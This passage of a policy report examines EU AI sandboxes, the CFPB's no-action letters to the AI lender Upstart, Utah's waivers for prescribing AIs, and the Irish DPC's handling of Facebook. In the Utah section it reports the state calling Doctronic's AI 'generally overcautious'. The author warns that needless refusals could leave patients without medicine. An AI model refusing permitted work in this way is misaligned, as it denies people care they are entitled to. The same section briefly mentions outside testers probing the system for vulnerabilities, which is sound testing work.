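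Nobody can yet observe regulatory arbitrage between sandboxes, because only one is known to have run. The French organisation that joined Spain's sandbox may have had no other to join. Once several are open, the Commission could present the same fictional product to each and compare the advice. The comparison would reveal inconsistent readings of the law before many firms had relied on them.

### Too few places, too late

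If all 27 member states ran a sandbox the size of Spain's, together they would have room for 324 systems in each round. The size of the shortfall depends on how many firms want a place.

| Estimate of demand | Firms or applications | Per place |
|---|---|---|
| Every company in the Commission's rough count of those with high-risk systems | 7,425 | 23 |
| 30% of them, the share of the Commission's SME panel that named uncertainty about scope and rules | 2,228 | 7 |
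| Applications at Spain's rate, scaled up by population | About 400 | 1.2 |

The first figure is too high as a measure of demand from small firms, because some of these companies are large and others can manage alone, although it omits firms with fewer than ten staff. The last figure is probably too low, because Spanish firms had only one month to apply, over the Christmas holidays, when the high-risk duties were more than a year and a half away. Demand should rise as the duties approach. Even the lowest estimate slightly exceeds the supply, which assumes 26 sandboxes in addition to Spain's.

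Timing may be the greater obstacle. The table assumes that the hiring-software company applies with a new version of its tool on the day of the deadline for opening a sandbox. It uses the time limits in the draft rules and the length of Spain's programme, and allows no time for agreeing a plan.

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Company applies | | 2 August 2027 |
| Authority decides | Up to 3 months | 2 November 2027 |
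| Duties for hiring tools begin | | 2 December 2027 |
| Project ends | 14 months after the decision | January 2029 |
| Company receives its exit report | Up to 2 months | March 2029 |

The company would get useful advice during the project, but its exit report would arrive 15 months after the duties began. If it wanted to sell the new version before then, it would have to complete its conformity assessment without the report. A shorter project on one or two legal questions would suit such a company better and let the same staff help more firms.

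## A no-action letter for an AI lender: the US consumer finance bureau and Upstart

A no-action letter offers a firm some protection from enforcement at the start, whereas a firm in an EU sandbox gets its written conclusion at the end of the project. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, gave its first such letter to Upstart, a company whose machine-learning model assesses borrowers for banks. Upstart held two letters between 2017 and 2022, then gave up the second because it wanted to change its model sooner than the bureau could review the changes.

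### What the letters covered

Upstart's model decides whether to approve a loan and at what interest rate. Besides credit scores and income, it uses information such as education and job history. This creates a legal risk under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal ban on discrimination in lending. If graduates of some universities are mostly white, a model that favours those universities may turn down more Black applicants without using anyone's race. Under disparate impact doctrine, a lender could be liable for that effect if it lacked a sufficient business reason for using the model, or if a less discriminatory model would have met its needs.

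In its application for the second letter, Upstart (2020) argued that the principle was clear, but not how to apply it to AI. Regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests but had not said what results would show an unjustified impact.

In the first letter, D'Angelo (2017), the official in charge of supervision and enforcement, wrote that staff had "no present intention" to recommend action against Upstart under the ECOA. The letter did not bind the bureau, and staff could revoke it at any time for any reason. The second letter was firmer and came with more duties, which the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2020) lists.

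| | September 2017 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise | Bureau staff | The bureau |
| Law covered | ECOA and its regulations | The same, plus the bureau's powers over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices |
| Product | Upstart's model for unsecured fixed-term loans | The same |
| Length | Three years | Three years |
| Reporting | Quarterly information on the model | Technical reports, performance reports and test results |
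| Testing | Approvals, prices and disparities, compared with a traditional model | Adverse impact and accuracy by group, access to credit, and research into less discriminatory models |
| Changes to the model | Staff could revoke the letter if a material feature changed | Upstart had to notify the bureau before any significant change |

### Upstart's results, published by the bureau

CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*, published in 2019, gives results from the first 22 months. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a hypothetical traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. It approved people with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, about twice as often.

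Upstart ran these analyses itself, and the bureau did not replicate them. Upstart also built the traditional model used for comparison, and a weak benchmark would have made its own model look better. Upstart nevertheless publicly attributed the figures to the bureau, with the words "According to the CFPB".

The results also showed no racial disparities that called for further analysis under Upstart's compliance plan. One of the plan's tests was whether disparities were larger than under the traditional model, which is a lenient comparison. Suppose the traditional model approves 40 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants. If the new model approves 27% more of each group, the numbers rise to about 51 and 25, and Black applicants are still half as likely as white applicants to be approved.

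An outside check was less favourable. Around the end of 2020, non-profit organisations objected to Upstart's use of educational data, and Upstart agreed to appoint an independent monitor. According to CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters*, the monitor found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals that disadvantaged Black applicants. Such disparities can be legal if the lender has a good enough reason for them. But the monitor and Upstart could not agree on how to assess compliance, and the monitor ended the arrangement.

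### Why Upstart gave up its letter

On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the bureau that it planned to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The bureau asked for more time to review them. On 27 May, Upstart asked the bureau to shorten the letter's term so that it would expire almost at once. The bureau treated this as a request to terminate the letter and granted it on 8 June.

In the termination order, the bureau also said it had "not performed the analysis necessary" to conclude whether the model broke the ECOA, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. By then Upstart had held a letter for almost five years and had sent regular reports. The bureau had collected a lot of data about compliance without reaching a view on it. It said the public might mistake the letter for an endorsement, so it would have to monitor the model more rigorously, which would take more time and staff.

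Upstart said it was leaving because it needed to keep its model accurate during "a period of significant economic change", and it also mentioned the bureau's changing priorities. It asked to leave three days after the bureau set up a new innovation office and played down letters to individual companies, according to Banking Dive, a trade news site. Both reasons probably mattered, since there was less point in waiting for a review under a scheme that seemed to be ending.

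The bureau's 2025 policy statement described the episode less favorably, referring to "bait-and-switch" tactics in which firms negotiated a letter and then materially changed the product. That description is hard to reconcile with Upstart's disclosures. In 2017 Upstart announced that its model "improves constantly", and its 2020 application mentioned nine major versions since 2014. Upstart also notified the bureau of the 2022 changes, as the letter required.

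Upstart's duties under the letter, including warning the bureau about changes and sending it test results, ended when the letter did. The company promised to keep testing every update before using it.

### A fixed letter for a changing model

A no-action letter covers a product as the company described it, but an AI company may retrain or redesign its model many times a year. Upstart had nine major versions in six years, or one every eight months, so a three-year letter would cover four or five of them. If the bureau took three months to review each version, Upstart would be waiting for more than a third of the letter's term. The same problem can arise with any promise about a named AI product, including Utah's agreements to relax rules for individual AI companies.

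Delaying a model update can also hurt borrowers. When prices and wages change quickly, an old model may approve people who cannot repay and refuse people who can. But a faulty update can do harm just as quickly. According to the CFPB, Upstart's bank partners made 1.3 million loans in 2021, totalling $11.8 billion. That is about 25,000 loans a week.

One possible fix is a deadline for the bureau. Under its January 2025 policy, a letter would lapse automatically if the product changed materially without approval, but the bureau expected to decide on requests for changes within 30 days. The 30 days would start only when the bureau considered the request complete, and the policy stated no consequence for missing the target. The bureau would also need the specialists to meet the deadline, and in 2022 it was still not ready after 44 days.

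Another fix is to agree in advance which changes are allowed. The letter could let Upstart retrain its model on newer repayment data whenever it liked, and add variables of agreed types if the new version passed set tests for accuracy and disparities. Any other change would still need a review. Each version would have to be compared with the one the bureau originally reviewed, not the one before it. Otherwise, ten updates that each widened a gap by half a percentage point could together widen it by five points without any of them failing.

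Upstart was already doing much of this testing, so the extra work might have been modest. The difficulty is that regulators had not set a pass mark, and Upstart and its monitor could not agree on how to judge compliance. If the bureau set one, it could publish it for every lender, and fewer lenders would need a letter. Even with a pass mark, the many new variables of April 2022 might have fallen outside the permitted changes.

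For larger changes, the bureau could allow a limited trial while it reviewed them. At the 2021 rate, a two-month trial of the new version on 5% of loans would have covered about 11,000 loans, enough to reveal large differences in approvals. Defaults would take much longer to appear, and applicants in the trial would bear the risk of a bad model.

### Marketing a regulator's approval

The bureau announced in May 2022 that its letters and its sandbox had "proved to be ineffective", and that some participants had publicly claimed benefits it had not given them (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2022). In September it formally ended both policies. CFPB's *Statement on Competition and Innovation* (2022) concluded that they did not advance innovation that benefited consumers, were not transparent enough and did not allow enough public participation. The statement contains no figures on loans, prices or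 complaints to support that conclusion.

The clearest example of misuse came from the sandbox, which could give a firm more protection than a letter. In December 2020 the bureau approved a Payactiv product that advances workers part of their wages before payday. The bureau concluded that the product was not "credit", which gave Payactiv a safe harbour from liability under the federal law on loan disclosures. It later found evidence that Payactiv was using the approval in its marketing to suggest that the bureau endorsed the product. When the bureau warned in June 2022 that it might end the approval, Payactiv asked it to do so.

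The bureau's complaint about Upstart partly concerned competition. Other companies had similar models, but Upstart became a market leader after receiving its letter, and outsiders seem to have taken the letter as evidence that its model was legal. Upstart went public about two weeks after the second letter. This doesn't prove that the letters caused its growth, because a company able to win the first letter may already have been stronger than its rivals.

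In January 2025 the bureau revived both schemes with conditions meant to prevent these problems. It would not give a letter on any topic to only one firm, and would invite the applicant's competitors to apply. Recipients could not advertise their letters. The public would have 60 days to comment on each application, and the bureau would refuse firms that had faced enforcement action under consumer finance law in the previous five years.

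These terms would have made the scheme fairer but less attractive to a small firm. A start-up would pay to prepare an application, and the bureau would then offer its rivals the same protection. A start-up that the bureau could not already inspect would also have to accept inspections, which would deter founders who are afraid to call a regulator.

Industry groups defended the original schemes. The Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents small banks, had supported both (ICBA, 2022). Upstart credited the process with making it "a better company". The letters made Upstart test for discrimination and show the bureau the results, whereas a rival with a similar model and no letter had no such agreement. *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that some state attorneys general thought such schemes gave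 useful certainty to products that helped consumers, while others objected that they undermined state enforcement.

### Promises that change with the administration

| Date | What the bureau did |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | Began offering letters, under a policy designed to produce only a few a year |
| September 2019 | Simplified applications, widened the letters' protection and added a sandbox |
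| September 2022 | Ended both policies |
| January 2025 | Revived both with stricter conditions |
| May 2025 | Withdrew both, along with 65 other guidance documents |

The January 2025 policies appeared days before a change of president, and the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025) pointed out that the new leadership could rescind them immediately. The bureau withdrew them after four months. The withdrawal notice described the decision as "not necessarily final", according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, but the bureau does not appear to have published a replacement by December 2026.

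The bureau has instead removed much of the federal risk that Upstart's letters covered. Under a rule in force since 21 July 2026, it no longer recognises disparate impact under the ECOA, and had already stopped looking for it (Venable, 2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Adopts ‘Lighter Touch’ Bank Supervision Amid Funding Battle* (2026) reports that lenders are also finding the bureau's examinations easier to pass. A lender therefore has less need for a letter now, but a future director could reverse these policies too. Courts may not accept the bureau's new reading of the ECOA, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Disparate-impact claims also remain possible under housing law and many state laws.

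Such reversals make a regulator's promise worth less from the day it is made. Suppose a three-year letter saves a lender $100,000 a year in legal risk. It is worth $300,000 if the lender trusts it to last, but only $200,000 if there is an even chance that new leadership will end it after the first year. The chance of a change is high, because a three-year letter issued at a random point in a four-year presidential term has a 75% chance of outlasting the term.

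New leadership can make a letter less useful without cancelling it, by reviewing changes more slowly or more strictly. A large bank can absorb that loss, but a start-up may have built its only product around the letter's promise.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, suggested that putting such schemes into law could make them more stable. A new director could then not abolish them just by issuing a notice, but could still decline to grant any letters.

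### How many small firms got a letter?

Very few small firms benefited. CFPB's *Granted applications* names nine organisations across all its innovation schemes. Three companies got their own no-action letters: Upstart, Bank of America and J.P. Morgan Chase. The housing department got one on behalf of housing counselling agencies, which may have helped some small non-profits. The other five were two banking associations, the non-profit Build Commonwealth, Payactiv and the software company Brace.

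The bureau did not publish the firms' sizes, but at most three of the companies, Upstart, Brace and Payactiv, could have been small when they applied. Upstart was probably no longer small by the time its partners were lending $11.8 billion a year. It already had outside legal help in 2017, when the bureau addressed its first letter to Upstart's lawyer at Paul Hastings, a large corporate law firm.

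## Utah's agreements to relax rules for named AI companies

Unlike Upstart's letters, Utah's agreements can set aside a state rule for one company. In return, the company accepts safeguards and shares data with the state. In October 2026, Utah used this power to let an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to people who had not seen a doctor.

### What an agreement does

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside the state's Department of Commerce. Under the act, as amended, a company can apply to the office if a state law or rule hinders its AI product. The resulting "regulatory mitigation agreement" can waive the rule, reduce fines, or give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend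 it twice, for a maximum of three years. The office must audit the company during the agreement and can end the agreement at any time.

The office does not appear to publish its staff numbers. It has signed agreements with at least seven companies since December 2024, or about four a year.

| Company | What its AI does |
|---|---|
| ElizaChat | Offers mental-health support to teenagers |
| Dentacor | Helps diagnose dental conditions from X-rays |
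| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions for chronic conditions |
| Legion Health | Renews some psychiatric prescriptions |
| August AI | Renews routine prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | Prescribes acne treatments |
| Expect Fitness | Designs pelvic-floor exercise plans |

The companies' sizes are not public either, but most seem to be start-ups. In October 2026 the office also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Both are large hospital groups, though it is unclear whether their contracts waive any rules.

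Applying takes a lot of work for a small company. The office's guide, *Regulatory Relief Process*, lists eight steps, including a short proposal of two to ten pages and a full one of 20 to 50 pages or more. Outside experts review the full proposal. The company must also demonstrate its product and show that it has enough money and expertise. The office publishes the final proposal with trade secrets removed, so later applicants can at least see which safeguards the office accepted.

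### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla charges from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Adults in Utah submit medical details and photographs of their face through the app, and the AI can prescribe from a short list of approved creams and gels, but not pills. It must block people who are pregnant or have severe acne, among others, or pass them to a human.

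A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, which would bring the total for the first two stages to 600.

The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets general rules for such pilots, some of which are stricter. Two physicians must approve each first-stage prescription. Before the pilot moves to the next stage, the AI must have matched the physicians' judgement at least 95% of the time and never missed a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy. The office wants to see this record "across hundreds of cases", which a first stage of 100 patients would not normally provide.

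Most of the law still applies to Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) preserves injured patients' right to sue under any law it does not waive. Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. The company also may not sell patients' data or imply that the state endorses its product, though it may make factual statements about the agreement.

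### Results from the earlier pilots

ElizaChat's agreement dates from 2 December 2024. Utah requires a licence to provide mental-health therapy, and a chatbot that talks to unhappy teenagers could easily end up providing it. The agreement gives ElizaChat 30 days to correct the app if that happens, and requires a procedure for passing severe cases to trusted adults, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. The company was to introduce the app in stages in participating school districts. The office does not appear to have published any results or the number of students who used the app.

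An AI from Doctronic, a New York start-up, began renewing prescriptions in Utah around the end of 2025. It could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs but could not start a new treatment or change a dose, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and the state.

After about three months, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. But a licensed practitioner was still authorising every renewal, so the lack of known incidents is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be on its own. The cases in which the AI and the clinicians disagreed are better evidence, and Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in every such case it reported. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients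 benefited.

In slides for its Medical Licensing Board, Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. It also described the system as generally overcautious, "which is good". Overcaution is good while physicians correct the AI, but once they no longer do so, a needless refusal could leave someone with diabetes without medicine.

### What 100 or 500 reviewed cases can reveal

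Suppose Nolla's AI makes a certain error once in every 200 prescriptions, at random. The chance that a physician who reviews n cases will see it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/200)^n.

| How often the error occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100 cases | Chance of seeing it in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in 200 | 39% | 92% |
| Once in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

The first stage catches common errors but would probably miss this one. The second stage would probably expose it, but the AI issues those 400 prescriptions before anyone checks them, and on average two would contain the error. Even 500 cases without an error would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 167 prescriptions contain an error.

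The table's figures also depend on physicians recognising every error in the cases they review. If they recognise half, the 92% falls to 71%. A physician who sees the same photographs as the AI may make the same mistake, and cannot know that a patient has concealed a pregnancy. Physicians may also go along with the AI's recommendation once they have seen it. Asking them to choose a treatment before they see it would reduce this.

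Finding an error does not necessarily stop the pilot. The 95% threshold allows five disagreements in 100 cases, so the company could pass despite this error unless it involved a hard stop. Somebody has to judge how serious each disagreement is. Legion's agreement, which covers psychiatric drugs, sets a higher threshold of more than 98% agreement over the first 250 cases and 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. A lower threshold for acne cream is reasonable because a mistake usually does less damage.

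The office has already improved one of these tests. Doctronic could originally seek to leave its first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. If those were spread evenly over ten groups of drugs, physicians would have reviewed 25 cases per group, with only a 12% chance of seeing an error that occurred once in 200 cases within a group. Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group, which raises the chance to 71%.

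Sampling is much weaker. Suppose Nolla eventually issues 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 10% of them, the minimum in the office's general rules. The AI would make the error about once a week, and each weekly sample would have a 10% chance of including it. Finding the first case would take about ten weeks on average, and by then about ten patients would have received a faulty prescription. Sampling is still worth doing, because a software update could introduce an error that was absent from the first 500 cases.

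The company also has a financial reason to want lighter review. At an assumed $200 an hour, two five-minute reviews cost about $33, more than six months of Nolla's lowest subscription fee. The physicians overseeing the pilot include Nolla's own chief medical advisor. The office plans to have independent auditors check decision logs. Those auditors matter more than usual because a physician who works for the company may be reluctant to keep disagreeing with its product.

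### Doctors object

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the state recommending that it suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They feared that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight, and warned against letting financial motives override doctors' obligations.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that later phases depended on proven safety, and that they could cancel the pilot. They denied any interest in a company's profits. They also complained that the board members had bypassed the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

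The reply was convincing about the first phase. It was harder to establish what evidence would justify the later phases, in which a patient could receive a drug before any physician had looked at the case. The state offered to review the pilot's data with the board, but did not specify in its letter what results would be good enough.

National critics raised similar points. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the American Medical Association objected that AI lacks the full clinical context and accountability to decide on renewals by itself, and should support physicians instead of replacing them. A March 2026 analysis in JAMA Health Forum, as described by TechRepublic, credited Utah with meaningful safeguards but found little evidence from before the launch and called for independent evaluation and public reporting.

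The state has made changes in response to some of these concerns. It arranged for outsiders to validate Doctronic's data and removed two drugs from the approved list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. A working group of the Medical Licensing Board now reviews proposals before the office approves them. Every prescription also carries the name of a licensed physician, and companies must have insurance or set aside their own money for claims. An injured patient therefore has someone to bring a claim against, but the named physician may never have seen the patient's case.

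Utah also cannot waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device and need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal program, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Does an agreement teach compliance?

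Utah's agreement with Nolla does little to improve compliance with the rule it waives. Nolla is learning to meet duties it negotiated with the state, such as monthly reports and automatic referral of difficult cases, rather than to run a service in which a clinician writes every prescription. If Utah turns those duties into a general rule, Nolla will be ready for it and its competitors will get the same freedom. Otherwise, when the agreement ends, Nolla must pay clinicians to approve every prescription or withdraw the product.

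ElizaChat's terms are closer to help with compliance, because they keep the licensing rule in place and give the company a month to correct a breach. In 2026 the legislature added "joint interpretation agreements", in which the office and another agency clarify how a rule applies to a product without waiving it. Such an agreement would suit the hiring-software company better than a waiver, but none seems to be public yet.

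Utah collects better evidence than most schemes that only give advice, because companies must report their errors and the office must audit them. But the audits check only whether Doctronic kept to its agreement. The legislature needs to know whether patients do as well as they would with a human prescriber, who also makes mistakes, to decide whether to change the underlying rule. The office could have physicians review a random mix of AI and human prescriptions without telling them which were which.

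Texas offers a similar pilot framework, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. At the federal level, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, but it does not appear to have become law by December 2026. The bill would let AI developers seek waivers of federal regulations through the White House science office. Applications would be approved automatically if the responsible agency did not respond within 90 days, as Loesel (2025) explains in *Putting Our AI Regulations to the Test*. In Utah, by contrast, no pilot can start until the agency has signed the agreement.

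## Ireland's data protection regulator and Facebook: the risk of capture

Help desks, sandboxes and negotiated waivers bring regulators into closer contact with companies, and critics fear this weakens enforcement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has faced this criticism for years. It met Facebook repeatedly before the company changed its legal ground for using people's data in 2018, and in 2021 it drafted a decision accepting the new ground. Other European regulators overruled it. The campaign group noyb accuses the DPC of agreeing the change with Facebook in advance, which the DPC denies.

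### How to recognise capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore state what the public interest was, so that others can dispute it, and show that policy moved away from it. A decision can happen to benefit companies, so they should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move and plausibly caused much of it.

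Claims of regulatory capture often lack evidence that the industry improperly influenced the regulator. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the abolition of America's new railroad regulator because, he said, such bodies come to take the railroads' view as they age. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it only records one lawyer's prediction. Moss and Carpenter give another weak example in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. In 1927 the US radio regulator refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep rivals out. Historical research found no sign that the stations had applied improper pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the refusal.

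Capture also comes in degrees. In simplified form, the net value of a regulatory scheme is

B − K − C,

where B is its benefit to the public, K its cost and C the loss that capture causes. Suppose a help desk produces better compliance worth £10 million a year and costs £3 million. If its friendliness towards companies lets through breaches that cost the public £2 million, the desk is still worth having, and Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak. If those breaches cost £8 million, the public would be better off without the desk, and the capture is strong.

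An industry can influence a regulator through pressure, such as threats of lawsuits or political retaliation. It can also have influence because officials come from the industry or hope to work there. Finally, officials who deal with companies every week can start to think like them and believe that helping them serves the public.

Advice most directly encourages a regulator to share a company's outlook, because an adviser spends hours on the company's problem as the company describes it. It may also lead to job offers, but it does little to help the company threaten the regulator. In the Facebook case, noyb also warned that a regulator may be reluctant to punish a practice it helped to shape.

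### Ten meetings

Under the GDPR, a company can use personal data if people consent, which they can refuse to do or later withdraw. It can also use data it needs to carry out a contract, as an online shop needs an address to deliver a parcel. When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, Facebook switched its legal ground from consent to contract. Users had to accept its terms to have an account, and Facebook treated personalised advertising as part of the service it promised in those terms.

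noyb filed complaints the same day. The DPC took charge of the Facebook case for the whole EU, because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin.

noyb's *Overview over Cooperation between Irish DPC and Facebook* (2021) reproduces two statements by the company. In September 2018 Facebook wrote to the DPC that the two had held "10 meetings" covering many of the issues in the case, and that it had not materially changed its approach since. In November it told an Austrian court that it had developed its legal framework "after extensive consultation" with the DPC.

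In reasons attached to its draft decision, the Data Protection Commission (2021) replied that it had never approved or jointly developed any company's approach. It said it gave only high-level feedback and told every organisation that consulted it that the organisation remained responsible for complying with the law. It added that if Facebook had relied on the meetings to defend a practice, that was Facebook's error. The Commission's *Statement from DPC regarding allegations made in media publications* (2021) adds that the Commission discussed the contract ground only to probe Facebook's reasoning, and that several other EU regulators attended one of the meetings.

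The two sides agree that the meetings took place but disagree about what the DPC said in them. According to noyb, the DPC has not disclosed what was said. The DPC's account of the meetings ends in March 2018 and noyb's in May, but Facebook told the Austrian court that they ran until July. If July is right, the DPC was still consulting with a company that was already the subject of a complaint. Facebook's September letter, however, places the ten meetings before the company changed its terms.

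Whatever the DPC said, Facebook got an argument to use in court, much as some American companies used a regulator's letter in their marketing.

### From draft guidelines to a €390 million fine

In 2018 the DPC also led the European Data Protection Board's drafting of EU guidelines on the contract ground. The Board brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. noyb obtained the drafts through a freedom of information request. The Board had blacked out the regulators' names, so noyb had to infer who wrote what. The DPC later confirmed that it had led the work and that many colleagues had rejected its position.

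The October 2018 draft loosened the requirement that a company strictly need the data, and included examples in which social networks relied on their terms to use data for advertising. One regulator called an example "contrary to everything we believe in". Another complained that the draft had deleted 90% of their earlier analysis of necessity, and one noticed that all the examples seemed to be about social networks. The DPC replied that the strict approach was "not clearly supported in law".

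The final guidelines of October 2019 were stricter. The DPC says it rewrote the draft to reflect the majority's view and that its version became the basis of the final text. However, noyb believes another regulator took over the drafting.

Two years later the DPC nevertheless took the broad view again. In a draft decision, it accepted the contract ground because it considered personalised advertising a core element of Facebook's service, according to Hunton's *Irish DPC Draft Decision Permits Facebook to Rely on Contractual Necessity*. But it found that Facebook had failed to explain its legal ground clearly, and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for that, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

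The Board overruled the DPC in December 2022. On 4 January 2023 the DPC announced its final decisions, fining Facebook €210 million and Instagram €180 million (Data Protection Commission, 2023). Facebook's fine was about six to seven and a half times what the DPC had proposed. IAPP's *Irish DPC fines Meta 390M euros over legal basis for personalized ads* reports that Meta, the parent company of both services, got three months to comply. When the decisions were announced, Facebook had used the contract ground for more than four and a half years.

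The courts have since supported the Board. In July 2023, in a German case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can rely on the contract ground only for data use that is objectively indispensable to the contract. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the DPC accepted the Board's finding on this point but challenged its order to open new investigations into Meta's services. The EU's General Court dismissed that challenge in January 2025. Law Society Gazette's *DPC’s challenge to EDPB powers dismissed* quotes the judges as saying the Board uses this power only where there is "a clearly identified shortcoming" in the lead regulator's analysis. The ruling is a serious criticism of how the DPC handled the case, but the court was deciding on the Board's powers, not the DPC's motives.

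### Capture or honest disagreement?

The public arguably had an interest in being able to refuse personalised advertising without losing their accounts, though some might say that users gain more from a free service funded by advertising. Either way, users did not seem to know what they had agreed to. In a survey of 1,000 Facebook users that noyb commissioned, 64% thought they had given consent and only 1.6% thought they had made a contract about advertising, according to noyb's *Irish DPC greenlights Facebook's "GDPR bypass"*.

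There is also evidence that the DPC moved away from earlier guidance. Other regulators objected that its 2018 draft contradicted guidance from 2014, which had required a strict reading of the contract ground. The DPC then defended its broad reading in 2018 and 2021. The Board stopped that reading from becoming EU policy, but Facebook benefited in the meantime.

The evidence that Facebook caused the shift is much weaker. Facebook clearly wanted this outcome and had ten meetings in which to argue for it, but no published document shows that the meetings changed anyone's mind. The DPC says it drew on contract law in the common-law tradition, which Ireland shares with Britain but with few other EU countries. That explanation is plausible, because an Irish lawyer with no contact with Facebook could have reached the same view.

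| Evidence | If Facebook changed the DPC's view | If the DPC disagreed honestly | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPC's view before the meetings | Strict | Already broad, or not yet formed | Unpublished |
| Treatment of other companies | Stricter than for Facebook | The same | Unclear |
| Reasons given | Close to the company's arguments | Drawn from independent legal sources | Common-law reasoning, but examples mainly about social networks |
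| Response to defeat | Continued resistance | Acceptance of the ruling | Accepted the finding on the contract ground, fought the order to investigate further |

The first row would be the most informative. If DPC staff had written in 2017 that social networks could not use the contract ground, then changed their position after the meetings without a new legal argument, the case for capture would be strong. If they had already favoured the broad reading, the meetings would matter much less. A reversal alone would not prove capture, because a company can also persuade a regulator with a good argument.

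Capture is hardest to tell apart from honest disagreement when officials share the company's outlook, because they believe what they are saying. Carpenter and Moss would still count this as capture if the company had set out to shape that outlook and the public was worse off as a result.

The DPC has also acted against Facebook, for example by raising concerns that delayed the launch of the company's dating feature. By September 2026 the DPC had fined companies a total of about €4.5 billion, of which they had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Neither figure is much evidence for or against capture, because other regulators pushed up some of the fines and the DPC can't collect a fine until an Irish court confirms it.

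### A commissioner from the industry

The dispute resumed in September 2025, when the Irish government named Niamh Sweeney as the DPC's third commissioner. Sweeney had worked in public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, and later for the payments company Stripe. A data protection lawyer says in RTÉ's *European Commission has 'no powers' to intervene in Sweeney appointment* that all previous commissioners had come from the public sector.

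More than 40 civil society groups objected to Sweeney's appointment in a letter to the European Commission, EDRi's *Concerns Regarding the Independence of the Irish Data Protection Commission* (2025). They warned that any non-disclosure agreement between Sweeney and a company the DPC regulates would increase the risk. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a formal complaint, arguing that the selection panel had included no technical experts, according to Law Society Gazette's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025). The Commission replied that it had no power to act on such appointments, and Ireland's justice department said it was fully satisfied with the process.

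Sweeney answered the critics at a conference in 2026. *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (Bracy, 2026) reports that the three commissioners had agreed she would take no part in decisions on Meta or Stripe, or on related matters from her time at those companies. She worked for Meta from 2015 to 2021, a period that includes the change of legal ground. It is less clear whether she could decide a case about Meta's conduct in 2025. Sweeney also argued that regulators need more people with industry experience.

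The appointment cannot explain decisions that the DPC made years earlier, and regulators do not always favour their former employers. In November 2026 The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State’s next online safety commissioner* (2026) reported a similar move at another Irish regulator. The incoming commissioner, Sinéad McSweeney, had taken Twitter to court in a case she settled in 2022. But two such appointments in little over a year may suggest to Irish officials that people can move from a technology company to a senior post regulating the industry, and perhaps that they can move the other way too.

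### Could a small firm capture a regulator?

Facebook told the DPC in 2018 that it had more than 4,000 personnel in Dublin. A company of that size can send specialists to ten meetings, appeal every adverse decision, and hire officials who leave. The 15-person hiring-software company can do none of this. It may ask a help desk one question and never speak to the same adviser again, so the two have no time to develop a shared outlook.

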